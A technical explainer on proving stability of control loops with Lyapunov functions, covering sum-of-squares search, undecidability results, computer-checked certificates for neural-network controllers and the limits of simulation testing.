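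The difficulty arises only far from the equilibrium. The quadratic V = x² + y² decreases at every non-zero state within 2.5 of the origin, so it certifies convergence from anywhere in that disc. More generally, Matthew Peet proved in 2009 that exponentially stable polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. An engineer whose system operates in a bounded region may not need the global certificate that polynomials cannot provide here.

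### Systems where polynomials fail near the equilibrium

Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, even close to the equilibrium. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) constructs such a system, of degree seven in two variables, using the function W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²). One part of the motion carries the state around closed curves on which W is constant, and a second part, much weaker near the origin, pushes the state inwards across them. W therefore decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system converges to the equilibrium from every starting point.

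No analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series near the equilibrium, can replace W. This rules out every polynomial. Near the origin, the function's lowest-degree terms dominate its other terms, and the circulating part of the motion dominates the rest of the motion. The sum of those lowest-degree terms cannot increase along the circulating motion, and because that motion returns to its starting point, the sum must stay constant around each curve. It must therefore be a multiple of some power of W. But the sum is a polynomial, and no positive power of W is a polynomial, because x² + y² and x⁴ + y⁴ share no factor.

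An earlier example, by Bacciotti and Rosier, needed an irrational coefficient, which a computer can't store exactly. The degree-seven system has whole-number coefficients, so even some stable systems that a computer can represent exactly have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

A still simpler example is a cubic system that Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found with the language model GPT-5.6 and checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It disproved a conjecture of Ahmadi and Parrilo about homogeneous systems, those whose terms all have the same degree. They had expected every stable one to have a polynomial Lyapunov function. In terms of distance r and angle θ, the system is

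ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r².

During each half turn, the state's distance from the origin grows 34-fold for part of the way, but by the end it is about 23 times smaller than at the start. A Lyapunov function must decrease even while the distance grows, so its value must depend strongly on direction. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) is one that works, and its values at the same distance differ by a factor of up to 22,000. Liu and Fitzsimmons proved that no polynomial of any degree varies with direction in the required way, but they also give an explicit ratio of polynomials that works.

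In both examples every eigenvalue at the origin is zero, so linearisation is inconclusive. If a polynomial loop's linearised eigenvalues all have negative real parts, Peet's theorem guarantees that a polynomial certificate exists on some bounded region, but finding it is the harder task.

### Sum-of-squares search

A polynomial V must satisfy two inequalities at every non-zero state: V > 0 and −V̇ > 0. Even checking whether one degree-four polynomial is positive can be intractable when it has many variables. Sum-of-squares search replaces each inequality with a stricter condition, that the polynomial equal a sum of squares of other polynomials. Such a sum can't be negative. Solvers generally return sums that are zero only at the equilibrium, as the proof requires.

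Take the system ẋ = −x − 2y², ẏ = −y + xy and the candidate V = x² + cy², where c is unknown. Then

−V̇ = 2x² + 2cy² + (4 − 2c)xy².

Unless c = 2, the last term makes this negative at some states far from the origin. With c = 2, it becomes 2x² + 4y², which is a sum of squares, so V = x² + 2y² proves convergence from every starting state.

For larger problems, the computer lists in a column m the products of variables that could appear inside the squares, and writes the polynomial as mᵀQm, where Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalue. Matching coefficients gives linear equations that connect Q to the unknown coefficients of V. Finding matrices that satisfy linear equations and have no negative eigenvalue is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve efficiently.

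The method also works for some neural networks. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes an input z and gives an output y, which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) describes the unit exactly with the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Korda tested the method on examples with up to 50 state variables, and on networks with several hundred units and up to 30 layers.

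Because the sum-of-squares condition is stricter than positivity, the search can miss a valid function of the very degree it is searching. Ahmadi and Parrilo, in *Converse Results on Existence of Sum of Squares Lyapunov Functions*, constructed a two-variable system for which V = ½(x₁² + x₂²) proves global convergence, with V̇ = −M(x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1), where

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares of polynomials. It has no terms in x alone or y alone, so the squared polynomials could contain only 1, xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term could then come only from squaring the xy terms, so its coefficient could not be negative, but in M it is −3.

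V̇ is zero at three states besides the origin, but the system does not stay at any of them, so LaSalle's principle completes the proof. V is the only quadratic that works, apart from rescaling, so a search at degree two finds nothing. At degree four, the solver finds a different Lyapunov function.

In another of their examples, a homogeneous system in two variables, searches at degrees two, four and six fail and a search at degree eight succeeds. A homogeneous polynomial in two variables is non-negative exactly when it is a sum of squares, so the failures prove that no polynomial of degree six or less works as a Lyapunov function. The solver returns "infeasible" at the lower degrees in both examples, although in the earlier example a Lyapunov function of that degree exists.

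Raising the degree of the Lyapunov polynomial takes much more computation. By Ahmadi and Parrilo's formula, going from degree four to degree eight increases the size of the semidefinite program from roughly 220 to 2,000 for a cubic system with 10 state variables, and from about 22,000 to 3.2 million for one with 50. They also showed that for any degree, there is a stable cubic system in just two variables that needs a polynomial of higher degree.

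### Limits on any method

Some obstacles apply to every algorithm, whether or not it searches for Lyapunov functions. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always answer correctly in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Strongly" means that this holds even when the coefficients are small numbers.

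The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dynamical system. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that make exactly one item true in each of many groups of three. The proof encodes it as a polynomial V of degree four that is positive at every non-zero state exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and defines the system as ẋ = −∇V(x), so the state moves in the direction that lowers V fastest. If the puzzle has no solution, V is a Lyapunov function and every motion converges to the origin. If it has one, the system has other equilibria arbitrarily close to the origin, and a motion that starts at one of them stays there. A fast test for stability would therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. The hard part is checking that V is positive, since the construction already supplies V.

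Ahmadi and Parrilo found that it is just as hard to decide whether a region of attraction contains a given ball, or whether a ball is invariant, so safety questions are no easier. Local exponential stability is much easier to decide, since it depends only on the eigenvalues of the linearised system.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly in finite time. In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether stability is decidable for polynomial systems with rational coefficients, and he later conjectured that it is not. In *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda (2026) proved undecidability for the weaker property that states starting near the equilibrium stay near it, and showed that the result holds even for systems with five state variables.

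Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide asymptotic stability for all homogeneous cubic systems with sufficiently many state variables. They used GPT-5.6 to produce the original results, and a Lean proof confirms them. Both proofs construct systems whose stability depends on whether a computer program ever halts.

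For homogeneous systems, stability is easier to confirm than instability. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every stable one has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials, so a search through increasing degrees eventually finds one. If the system is unstable, that search never ends, and no other procedure can detect every unstable case. An engineer whose search hasn't yet succeeded therefore can't tell in general whether running it longer would help.

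### Saturated loops and neural networks

In 2001, Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved the undecidability result closest to learned controllers. It concerns saturated linear systems, x⁺ = sat(Ax), where sat clips each component to the range from −1 to 1. No algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix A, whether such a system converges to zero from every starting state and stays near zero when it starts near zero.

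Two ReLU units reproduce the clipping exactly:

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

Korda's 2021 paper uses this identity to write every saturated linear system as a linear system with a ReLU controller. Global asymptotic stability is therefore undecidable for such controllers too, at least in discrete time. Löfberg (2026) points out in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that limiting the starting states to a bounded box does not make the problem decidable, because every trajectory of the saturated system enters the box after one step.

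The problem also arises without neural networks. Löfberg proved the same result for linear model predictive control, a standard industrial method in which the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The result holds even when the controller looks only one step ahead. Proofs of safety face a similar limit. According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), no algorithm can always decide whether a system under a ReLU controller reaches a given set of states, even when the machine is trivial and there is only one starting state.

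These theorems rule out a method that works for every network, but they do not show that any particular network is beyond proof. They also assume exact arithmetic. A system with a bounded state can imitate a program with unlimited memory only by storing that memory in ever finer digits of its state, and noise in a real machine would erase those digits. The results explain why verification tools can't guarantee an answer, but they are weak evidence that a practical controller with some margin for error can't be certified.

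### What a failed search means

A search for a Lyapunov certificate can fail because the system is unstable, because the family of candidate functions is too small, because the solver ran out of time, or because there is no usable model. A rule that rejects every controller without a certificate rejects the controller in all four cases, though only instability is a fault in the controller.

Failing to find a certificate does not prove that a loop is unstable. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, state that they can conclude nothing about stability when their test for ReLU loops is infeasible. Proving instability takes positive evidence, such as an eigenvalue with a positive real part. A second equilibrium, such as the one at x = 1 in the clipped loop, is enough to refute a claim that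 the loop converges from every start. But it refutes only certificates for regions that contain it, so the earlier certificate for starts between −1 and 1 is still valid.

When the family of functions is too small, the solver can sometimes prove that no function of the chosen degree meets the sum-of-squares conditions. This proof applies only to that degree. A global search for a polynomial Lyapunov function for ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y would fail at every degree, although the system is stable. The engineer can try a higher degree, a ratio of polynomials, a smaller region, or functions that are allowed to rise briefly. Raising the degree does not always help if the search covers only homogeneous polynomials. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has such a Lyapunov function of degree four but none of degree six.

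If the solver runs out of time or memory, the search does not even show that the chosen family contains no Lyapunov function, though results from searches that finished at lower degrees remain valid. For ReLU controllers, Korda's undecidability result implies that no formula can give in advance, for every stable system, how large a search must be to certify it. Any time limit set by such a formula would therefore be too short for some stable systems.

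Without a model, nobody can compute V̇, so the search for a certificate can't begin. A model may be missing because a supplier provides only a compiled simulator, or because nobody has usable equations for the friction and contact in a machine. In these cases, the lack of a certificate is not evidence for or against stability. Sometimes a model exists but does not suit the method. Korda's conditions describe ReLU units exactly but not smooth units such as tanh, which an engineer would have to approximate. A certificate for the approximation applies to the real controller only if the proof also accounts for the approximation error.

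## Computer-checked stability proofs for neural-network controllers

A neural network can represent Lyapunov functions that no polynomial can, so many researchers now train one network as the controller and a second as its Lyapunov function. Training can at best make the Lyapunov conditions hold at the states it samples. A separate program, the verifier, must then prove that they also hold at all the states in between.

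### The learner and verifier loop

The usual method alternates between a learner, which trains the networks, and the verifier.

1. The engineer chooses a box of states and sets up a controller and a candidate function V, both with adjustable weights.
2. The learner samples states in the box, computes V̇ at each, and adjusts the weights to make any positive values negative.
3. The verifier looks for a state that violates a condition.
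4. If it finds one, called a counterexample, the learner adds that state to the training data and returns to step 2.
5. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the loop ends with a certificate.

For the earlier loop with transient growth, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 20x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, the candidate V = x₁² + c·x₂² has one adjustable number, c, and can be checked by hand. V changes at the rate −2x₁² + 40x₁x₂ − 2c·x₂². The learner starts with c = 1, and the verifier returns the state (1, 1), where V rises at a rate of 36. V decreases at that state only if c > 19, so the learner tries 20. The verifier then returns (10, 1), where V rises at a rate of 160. V decreases there only if c > 100, so the learner tries 101. The third check succeeds because any c above 100 works for this loop.

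With thousands of weights, correcting V at one state can spoil it at another, and nothing guarantees that the loop will end.

Chang, Roohi and Gao applied the method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), training linear controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions for simple nonlinear systems. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues also used a neural network for the controller, and another to approximate the system being controlled. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues certified a controller for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They found counterexamples during training with a gradient search that took little compute, and ran the full verifier only at the end. They also certified a version that has to estimate its state from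 six lidar rays.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver searches for values that make a formula true. To check a certificate, the engineer gives the solver a formula that is true only for violations, which are states in the region where V̇ ≥ 0. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, V decreases throughout the region.

dReal, the solver that Chang and colleagues used, can handle sines, exponentials and other smooth functions. It encloses the states in a box and computes limits on V̇ over that box. If the upper limit is negative, it discards the box, and otherwise it splits the box and tries again. The user also sets a tolerance δ. When dReal answers that no solution exists, that is a proof. Its other answer means only that a solution exists once the constraints are loosened by δ, so it may be a false alarm.

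Near the equilibrium, V̇ approaches zero, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. In the clipped loop from the opening section, where ẋ = x + u and u is −2x limited to ±1, V = x² gives V̇ = −2x² near zero. With δ = 0.001, dReal could report a false violation anywhere within 0.022 of the equilibrium. Engineers therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check.

### Bound propagation with branching

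The verifier α,β-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower bound on a function over a box of states. In the clipped loop, a positive x falls at the rate F(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1). Suppose we want to prove that F is positive for every x from 0.1 to 0.9.

Bounding the two terms separately gives at least 0.1 for the first and at most 0.8 for the second, so F is at least −0.7, which is too weak to show that F is positive. α,β-CROWN instead replaces the ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Over this range 2x − 1 runs from −0.8 to 0.8, and the line through the two end points gives ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x − 0.1. Substituting this gives F ≥ x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1, so F is positive throughout the range. This bound is tighter because it takes into account that both terms depend on the same x.

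For a larger network, the program works backward from the output layer by layer, replacing each nonlinear operation with a line above it and a line below it. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the state, so its smallest value over a box is at a corner. If that value is not positive, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. The lines fit more closely on smaller boxes, and many ReLU units stay on or off across the whole box, which makes their lines exact. Li and colleagues say in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

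The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, but a certificate usually covers a sublevel set, the states where V(x) is below a chosen level ρ. For a digital controller, the tutorial's solution is to check that at every state in a surrounding box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by a fixed fraction in the next step and the next state is still in the box. Continuous-time systems are harder because the verifier also has to bound the gradient of V and its product with the velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose.

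The limits are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so training can improve them directly. Li and colleagues report that, on the planar quadrotor, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the structure of a ReLU network more directly. Such a network is linear on each of a finite number of flat-sided regions, so checking the corners of those regions is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant in each region, so only the machine's equations remain to be bounded. They illustrate the method on ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, the system with no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate network with eight units divides the square from −10 to 10 into 16 regions, ten of which contain violations that can be used in further training. They also prove that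 checking such networks is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no verifier can be fast on every case.

### When a finite grid becomes a proof

Sampling can also give a proof if there is a bound on how much V̇ can change between samples. V̇ has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. On a square grid with spacing h in n dimensions, no state is further than h√n/2 from a grid point, so V̇ at any state exceeds its value at the nearest grid point by at most Lh√n/2. If V̇ is below −Lh√n/2 at every grid point, it is therefore negative everywhere in the region. When the value of V̇ closest to zero in the region is −m, the grid needs a spacing h < 2m/(L√n).

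For the clipped loop with |x| between 0.1 and 0.9, L = 2 and the value of V̇ closest to zero is −0.02, at |x| = 0.1, so m = 0.02. The grid spacing must be below 0.02, which means just over 40 points on each side of zero. Extending the check inwards to |x| = 0.01 reduces m to 0.0002 and requires about 4,450 points on each side. Shrinking the radius of the excluded ball by a factor of 10 therefore requires a grid 100 times finer, and no uniform grid can extend the check all the way to the equilibrium.

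Uneven spacing greatly reduces the number of points needed. V̇ varies more slowly near zero, so with a separate Lipschitz constant for each stretch, seven points per side cover everything from 0.01 to 0.9. A verifier that splits boxes only where its bounds are too loose needs fewer boxes for the same reason.

The number of dimensions matters more. A box of width w needs about (wL√n/2m)ⁿ points. With w = 1.8, L = 2 and m = 0.02, that is about 16,000 points in two dimensions, 10¹⁴ in six and 10³⁰ in twelve. At a billion checks per second, the six-dimensional grid would take 32 hours and the twelve-dimensional one about 27 trillion years.

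The value of L also needs a proof. The steepest slope measured between samples is only a lower bound, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. Multiplying the largest gain of each layer gives a valid upper bound for a network, but it can be far too high. In six dimensions, an L that is ten times too large requires a grid with a million times as many points.

### Two-stage training and certified regions

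Earlier methods fixed the training box in advance, so the certified region could not extend beyond it. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) expanded the box during training and shaped V to mark the boundary of the true region of attraction.

They relied on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. For each starting state, one integrates a power of the state's size over the entire run, then applies tanh to bring the total between 0 and 1. The result is below 1 if the integral is finite and equals 1 if the run never converges. In the clipped loop, with x² as the integrand, the result is 0.12 for a start at 0.5, 0.78 at 0.9 and 0.997 at 0.99. It reaches 1 at x = 1, the edge of the region of attraction.

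In the first stage, the learner draws samples from inside and outside its current estimate of the region. Random samples would rarely land inside, because the final region for the cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) fills less than 1 per cent of its box. The learner simulates runs from inside the estimate and widens the box to include the furthest states that successful runs visit. In the second stage, it uses counterexamples to remove the remaining violations.

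Both training stages were necessary. After the first stage alone, the cart-pole controllers passed every trajectory test, but none of their certificates passed a counterexample search or a formal check. After the second stage, which trains on counterexamples, every controller passed the trajectory tests and its certificate passed both the search and the formal check. Without the first stage, no controller passed even the trajectory tests. The failed certificates after the first stage were weak evidence against the controllers, which already brought every sampled run to the target.

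The table gives results for seven of the test systems. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because each system has different state variables.

| System | State variables | Region volume | Strongest check passed for the region | α,β-CROWN time | dReal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | Proof | 3.9 seconds | 10.9 hours |
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | 302.5 | Proof | 3.0 seconds | 6 minutes |
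| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 1,169 | Proof | 3.9 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Vehicle path tracking, tighter steering limit | 2 | 73.8 | Proof | 3.7 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | Proof | 21 hours | No answer |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | Counterexample search | – | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | Simulated runs | – | – |

On the two-variable systems, the proved regions were two to six times larger than the best from earlier methods, and α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The cart-pole region was 330 times larger than the best earlier one. But verification took most of a day with four state variables, compared with seconds for two.

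For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report a region about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier one, but it passed only a search for counterexamples, so the figure is not a gain in proved volume. Results for the earlier methods also vary widely. Yang and colleagues' method reached a volume of 2.3 in Li and colleagues' comparison, while *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) reports 103 from similar training on a quadrotor with the same mass, size and thrust limits.

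In the two-stage results, simulated runs shape V so that the edge of the region lies near V = 1. The proof reached V = 0.98 or 0.99 in examples of the two-variable systems and 0.95 for the cart-pole, so it covered most of the range of V that simulation suggested. Because V is a trained approximation, these levels do not measure how much of the true region the proof missed.

The gap was much wider for the planar quadrotor. Counterexample searches found no violation up to about V = 0.89, but the verifier proved only that runs starting in V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set. This required checking only the thin band from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001, which a run must cross to leave the set, but the check still took 58 hours. The result proves safety if the set lies within the quadrotor's limits, but it does not prove convergence.

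For the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated runs all converged. In twelve dimensions, a million points are about as dense as a grid with three points along each axis. Longer searches often still found states where the proposed Lyapunov function V did not decrease, so the evidence that the controller is stable is stronger than the evidence that V is a valid Lyapunov function.

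### Letting the function rise briefly

A controller with a weak motor can't lift a pendulum upright in one movement. It has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build momentum, so any simple measure of distance from the target rises and falls on the way. A classical Lyapunov function has to decrease at every step of this manoeuvre, which makes it complicated and hard to find.

Long and colleagues use a weaker condition, developed by Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard for predictive control. It looks M steps ahead and gives each future value of V a non-negative weight, with an average weight of at least 1. The condition is

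(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x₀).

At least one of the next M values must then be lower than V(x₀), because otherwise the left side could not be smaller. Moving from each state to the next state with a lower value gives a decreasing sequence of values that tends to zero. These states are at most M steps apart, and a continuous system that starts close to the equilibrium cannot move far from it in M steps, so the state converges to the equilibrium.

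Consider a system in which the next value of x₁ is 2x₂ and the next value of x₂ is x₁/4. A run from (0, 1) goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.5). Every two steps halve the state, so the system is stable. But V = x₁² + x₂² goes from 1 to 4 to 0.25, so V fails the classical condition at the first step. With M = 2 and weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the left side of the new condition is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is less than 1. The new condition also holds from every other non-zero state.

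A classical Lyapunov function still exists here. For M = 2 and fixed weights that average 1, W(x₀) = V(x₀) + ½σ₂V(x₁) always decreases, and along this run it takes the values 4.6, 4.2 and 1.15. Long and colleagues propose a similar sum with a much smaller weight on V(x₁), but it fails on this example. With a weight of 0.05, which they allow, the sum rises from 1.2 to 4.0 in the first step. The weaker condition is useful in practice because a simple V can replace a more complicated W, but it does not make more systems certifiable in principle.

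Long and colleagues show the effect on a linear problem with a known answer. The machine is x⁺ = 2x + u, and the controller minimises the sum of x² + u² over time, discounted by a factor γ per step. This controller stabilises the machine exactly when γ is above 1/3. A standard one-step method, which adds a quadratic correction to the controller's own cost function, can prove stability only for γ above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowers the threshold to 0.62, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. At γ = 0.7 the controller roughly halves the state at every step, yet the one-step method cannot prove it stable. The failure comes from the method's choice of function, since V = x² would certify the loop.

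Under the relaxed condition, sublevel sets of V no longer keep the state inside, so a run may leave the certified region and come back. For one pendulum controller, Long and colleagues used weights of 0.4 and 1.6, which allow V to rise almost fivefold in one step. Their formal check also requires the intermediate states to stay in the surrounding box, so the certificate proves safety only if the whole box is safe.

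They applied the method to reinforcement-learning controllers that swing up a pendulum or a cart-pole, looking 15 and 20 steps ahead. The condition held at all 10,000 pendulum states and all one million cart-pole states they sampled. This is a test rather than a proof, because they did not combine the samples with a Lipschitz bound, although they describe it as certifying the controllers. The cart-pole sample is equivalent to a grid of about 32 points along each of four axes.

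They did obtain proofs with α,β-CROWN for smaller controllers that they trained together with V. Looking further ahead enlarged every certified region, though by very different amounts.

| System | Volume, one step | Volume, two steps | Volume, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The larger regions took longer to verify, because the verifier has to bound several successive states instead of one.

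### The quadrotor benchmark and its model

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, includes a test based on Lyapunov functions for a planar quadrotor. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses the quadrotor's usual equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines. A later version replaces those equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers that don't support trigonometric functions can take part.

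*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 80 instances of the later version. In each, the tool must prove or disprove that the conditions hold in a ring between two levels of V. α,β-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, each solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Two other tools, NNV and PyRAT, found nine and eight of the counterexamples, respectively, but proved nothing. Most verifiers still cannot produce proofs of this kind, even for a six-variable machine with simplified equations.

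The 68 proofs apply to the imitation, not to the quadrotor's equations. To transfer them, an engineer would need a limit ε on the difference between the velocities given by the imitation and by the equations throughout the region. The true V̇ could then exceed the proved one by at most ε times the size of V's gradient. In the clipped loop, an error of up to ε raises the upper bound on V̇ near zero from −2x² to −2x² + 2ε|x|, which is negative only for |x| > ε. It also shrinks the certified region from |x| < 1 to |x| < 1 − ε. The competition's description of the benchmark includes no such limit, so its results measure the verifiers and are not evidence that a real quadrotor is stable.

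A proof can cover a range of models if the verifier treats the unknown part of the model as an extra input, though each extra input adds a dimension for the verifier to split. In Li and colleagues' version for digital controllers, the Lyapunov function V loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step, and a disturbance adds at most ν. A state that starts in the set V ≤ ρ then stays there whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ. If V loses 10 per cent per step and disturbances add up to 0.02, this condition holds for any ρ of at least 0.2.

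### Errors in the verifier

The certificate also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the state the tool found, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing comparable to check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

These checks are sometimes wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as wrong or missing a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and solved 3,164 instances. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier paper's certificate for a small aircraft model had skipped parts of the region it was meant to check.

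Rounding can also change whether a condition holds. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the same counterexample sometimes violated a condition on one computer and satisfied it on another. A condition that holds by only a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail in the controller's rounded arithmetic. Requiring V to decrease by a definite amount guards against this, except close to the equilibrium, where the decrease tends to zero.

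### What the excluded ball can hide

Most of these methods prove nothing about convergence very close to the target. In the two-stage method, the verifier checks that V decreases wherever its value is between an inner level c₁ and an outer level c₂, and that no run leaves through the side of the box. Every run that starts in V ≤ c₂ then enters V ≤ c₁ and stays there, which establishes ultimate boundedness but not asymptotic stability.

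The inner set can contain a fault even when it is small. It took up less than 0.1 per cent of the region's volume in all the systems where Li and colleagues could measure it. Suppose a programming error adds 0.1 to the command in the clipped loop. Near zero the motion becomes ẋ = −x + 0.1, and the machine settles at 0.1 instead of its target, 0. V = x² rises between 0 and 0.1 and falls outside that interval, so a check that leaves out the ball |x| ≤ 0.1 finds no violation.

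Similar errors have appeared in published work. At the target, a controller must give exactly the command that keeps the system there. Li and colleagues found that Chang and colleagues' code for a path-following vehicle forced the command to zero at the target, where a vehicle on a curved path needs a non-zero steering command. They also tested controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released in 2024, and the one for the double integrator applied a push of 0.37 at the target instead of zero. In both cases the target was not an equilibrium, so the claimed proofs that the system converges to it were invalid. The two-stage method avoids this problem by building the correct command into the controller's formula.

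The excluded ball matters more for reinforcement-learning controllers because, as Long and colleagues note, they often settle near the target rather than on it. Long and colleagues excluded a ball of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. A cart-pole that kept oscillating inside its ball would have passed their test. Whether this matters depends on how accurately the machine has to hold its position.

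If the closed loop is smooth, linearisation can often prove convergence from the excluded set around the target. When every eigenvalue of the linearised system's matrix A has a negative real part, the quadratic function xᵀPx from the linear equation PA + AᵀP = −Q decreases close to the target. If q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, p is the largest eigenvalue of P, and the nonlinear remainder is at most k|x|² in size, the function decreases wherever 0 < |x| < q/(2pk). With q = 2, p = 1 and k = 10, that radius is 0.1. If a sublevel set of xᵀPx fits inside this radius and contains the whole excluded set, every run that enters the excluded set converges to the target. Together, the two proofs establish asymptotic stability for the model.

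## What simulation tests can and cannot establish

Engineers often have only simulated runs as evidence for a machine as complex as the twelve-variable quadrotor. They commonly accept a controller if its outputs stay bounded, nothing oscillates, and runs across the operating envelope succeed.

In the clipped loop (ẋ = x + u, with u = −2x limited to ±1), a run from x = 1.01, just outside the certified region, can meet all these criteria at first. After one second, the command has stayed within ±1, nothing has oscillated, and x has only reached 1.03. But x passes 2 after 4.6 seconds and 220 after ten. Tests that start between −0.9 and 0.9 all succeed, so they don't reveal this divergence.

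### Bounded commands and bounded states

A signal is bounded if its size never exceeds some fixed number. Engineers often check this only for the controller's output, which catches faults such as a division by zero or a command that grows at every step. But saturation bounds the command whatever the controller does. In the clipped loop, the command stays within ±1 in every run, including those that diverge, so no run can fail the check.

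Bounded commands keep the state bounded only on some machines. For ẋ = −x + u, x drifts back towards the range from −1 to 1 under any command within that range, so even a useless controller would keep it bounded. For ẋ = x + u, the state can grow without limit while the command stays at −1. A bounded command is therefore evidence of a bounded state only if the machine is input-to-state stable without its controller.

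A long stretch at the actuator's limit is a better warning sign, though not a decisive one. The runs from 0.99 and 1.01 both hold the command at −1 for the first 3.9 seconds, and then the successful run comes off the limit.

Checking the state directly is better still, but the run has to be long enough. Suppose a run passes if |x| stays below 2. A start at 1 + δ reaches 2 after ln(1/δ) seconds, so a one-second test passes every start up to 1.37. A ten-second test passes a diverging start only if it is within 0.00005 of 1. If the loop diverged at a rate of 0.01 per second instead of 1, the tests would have to be 100 times as long to give the same result.

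### Smooth divergence and harmless oscillation

"Nothing oscillated" has no single definition. An engineer might count how often the error changes sign, or measure how far it swings late in the run, and fail the run if either figure is too high.

This catches a common fault early. For the earlier machine x⁺ = 1.1x + u, the ideal command is u = −1.1x. If a programmer doubles the gain by mistake, the loop becomes x⁺ = −1.1x, and the error changes sign at every step while growing by 10 per cent. An error of 0.01 takes 42 steps to exceed 0.5, but the alternating sign is obvious after three or four.

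If the programmer instead leaves the command at zero, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x. The error grows just as fast but never changes sign, so the loop passes the test. In continuous time, the check can detect a complex pair of eigenvalues with a positive real part but not a single positive real eigenvalue. It can't detect anything in the clipped loop, because ẋ depends only on x. The state can therefore never return to a value it has left, so no controller of the form u = π(x) could make this machine oscillate.

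The same check rejects thermostats, walking robots and spacecraft that drift between thruster firings. It would pass the rounded loop, x⁺ = 1.1x − round(1.1x), after 15 steps and fail it after 20, although the error never exceeds 0.5. A more sensible rule limits the oscillation to a size the machine can tolerate, which is a bound on the state that applies whether or not the motion oscillates.

### Coverage of the operating envelope

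Engineers test a controller across its operating envelope by running it from a finite set of starting states and conditions. In the clipped loop, two successful runs from −0.9 and 0.9 are enough if the machine never starts outside that range.

But the envelope also includes the machine's properties. If the drift is 1.25x instead of x, the run from 0.9 diverges. An engineer who varied only the starting state would miss the failure.

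The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten values for each of seven state variables give ten million starting points, which would take one processor 12 days at a tenth of a second per run. Adding ten values each for load and wind would raise the total to a billion and the time to three years.

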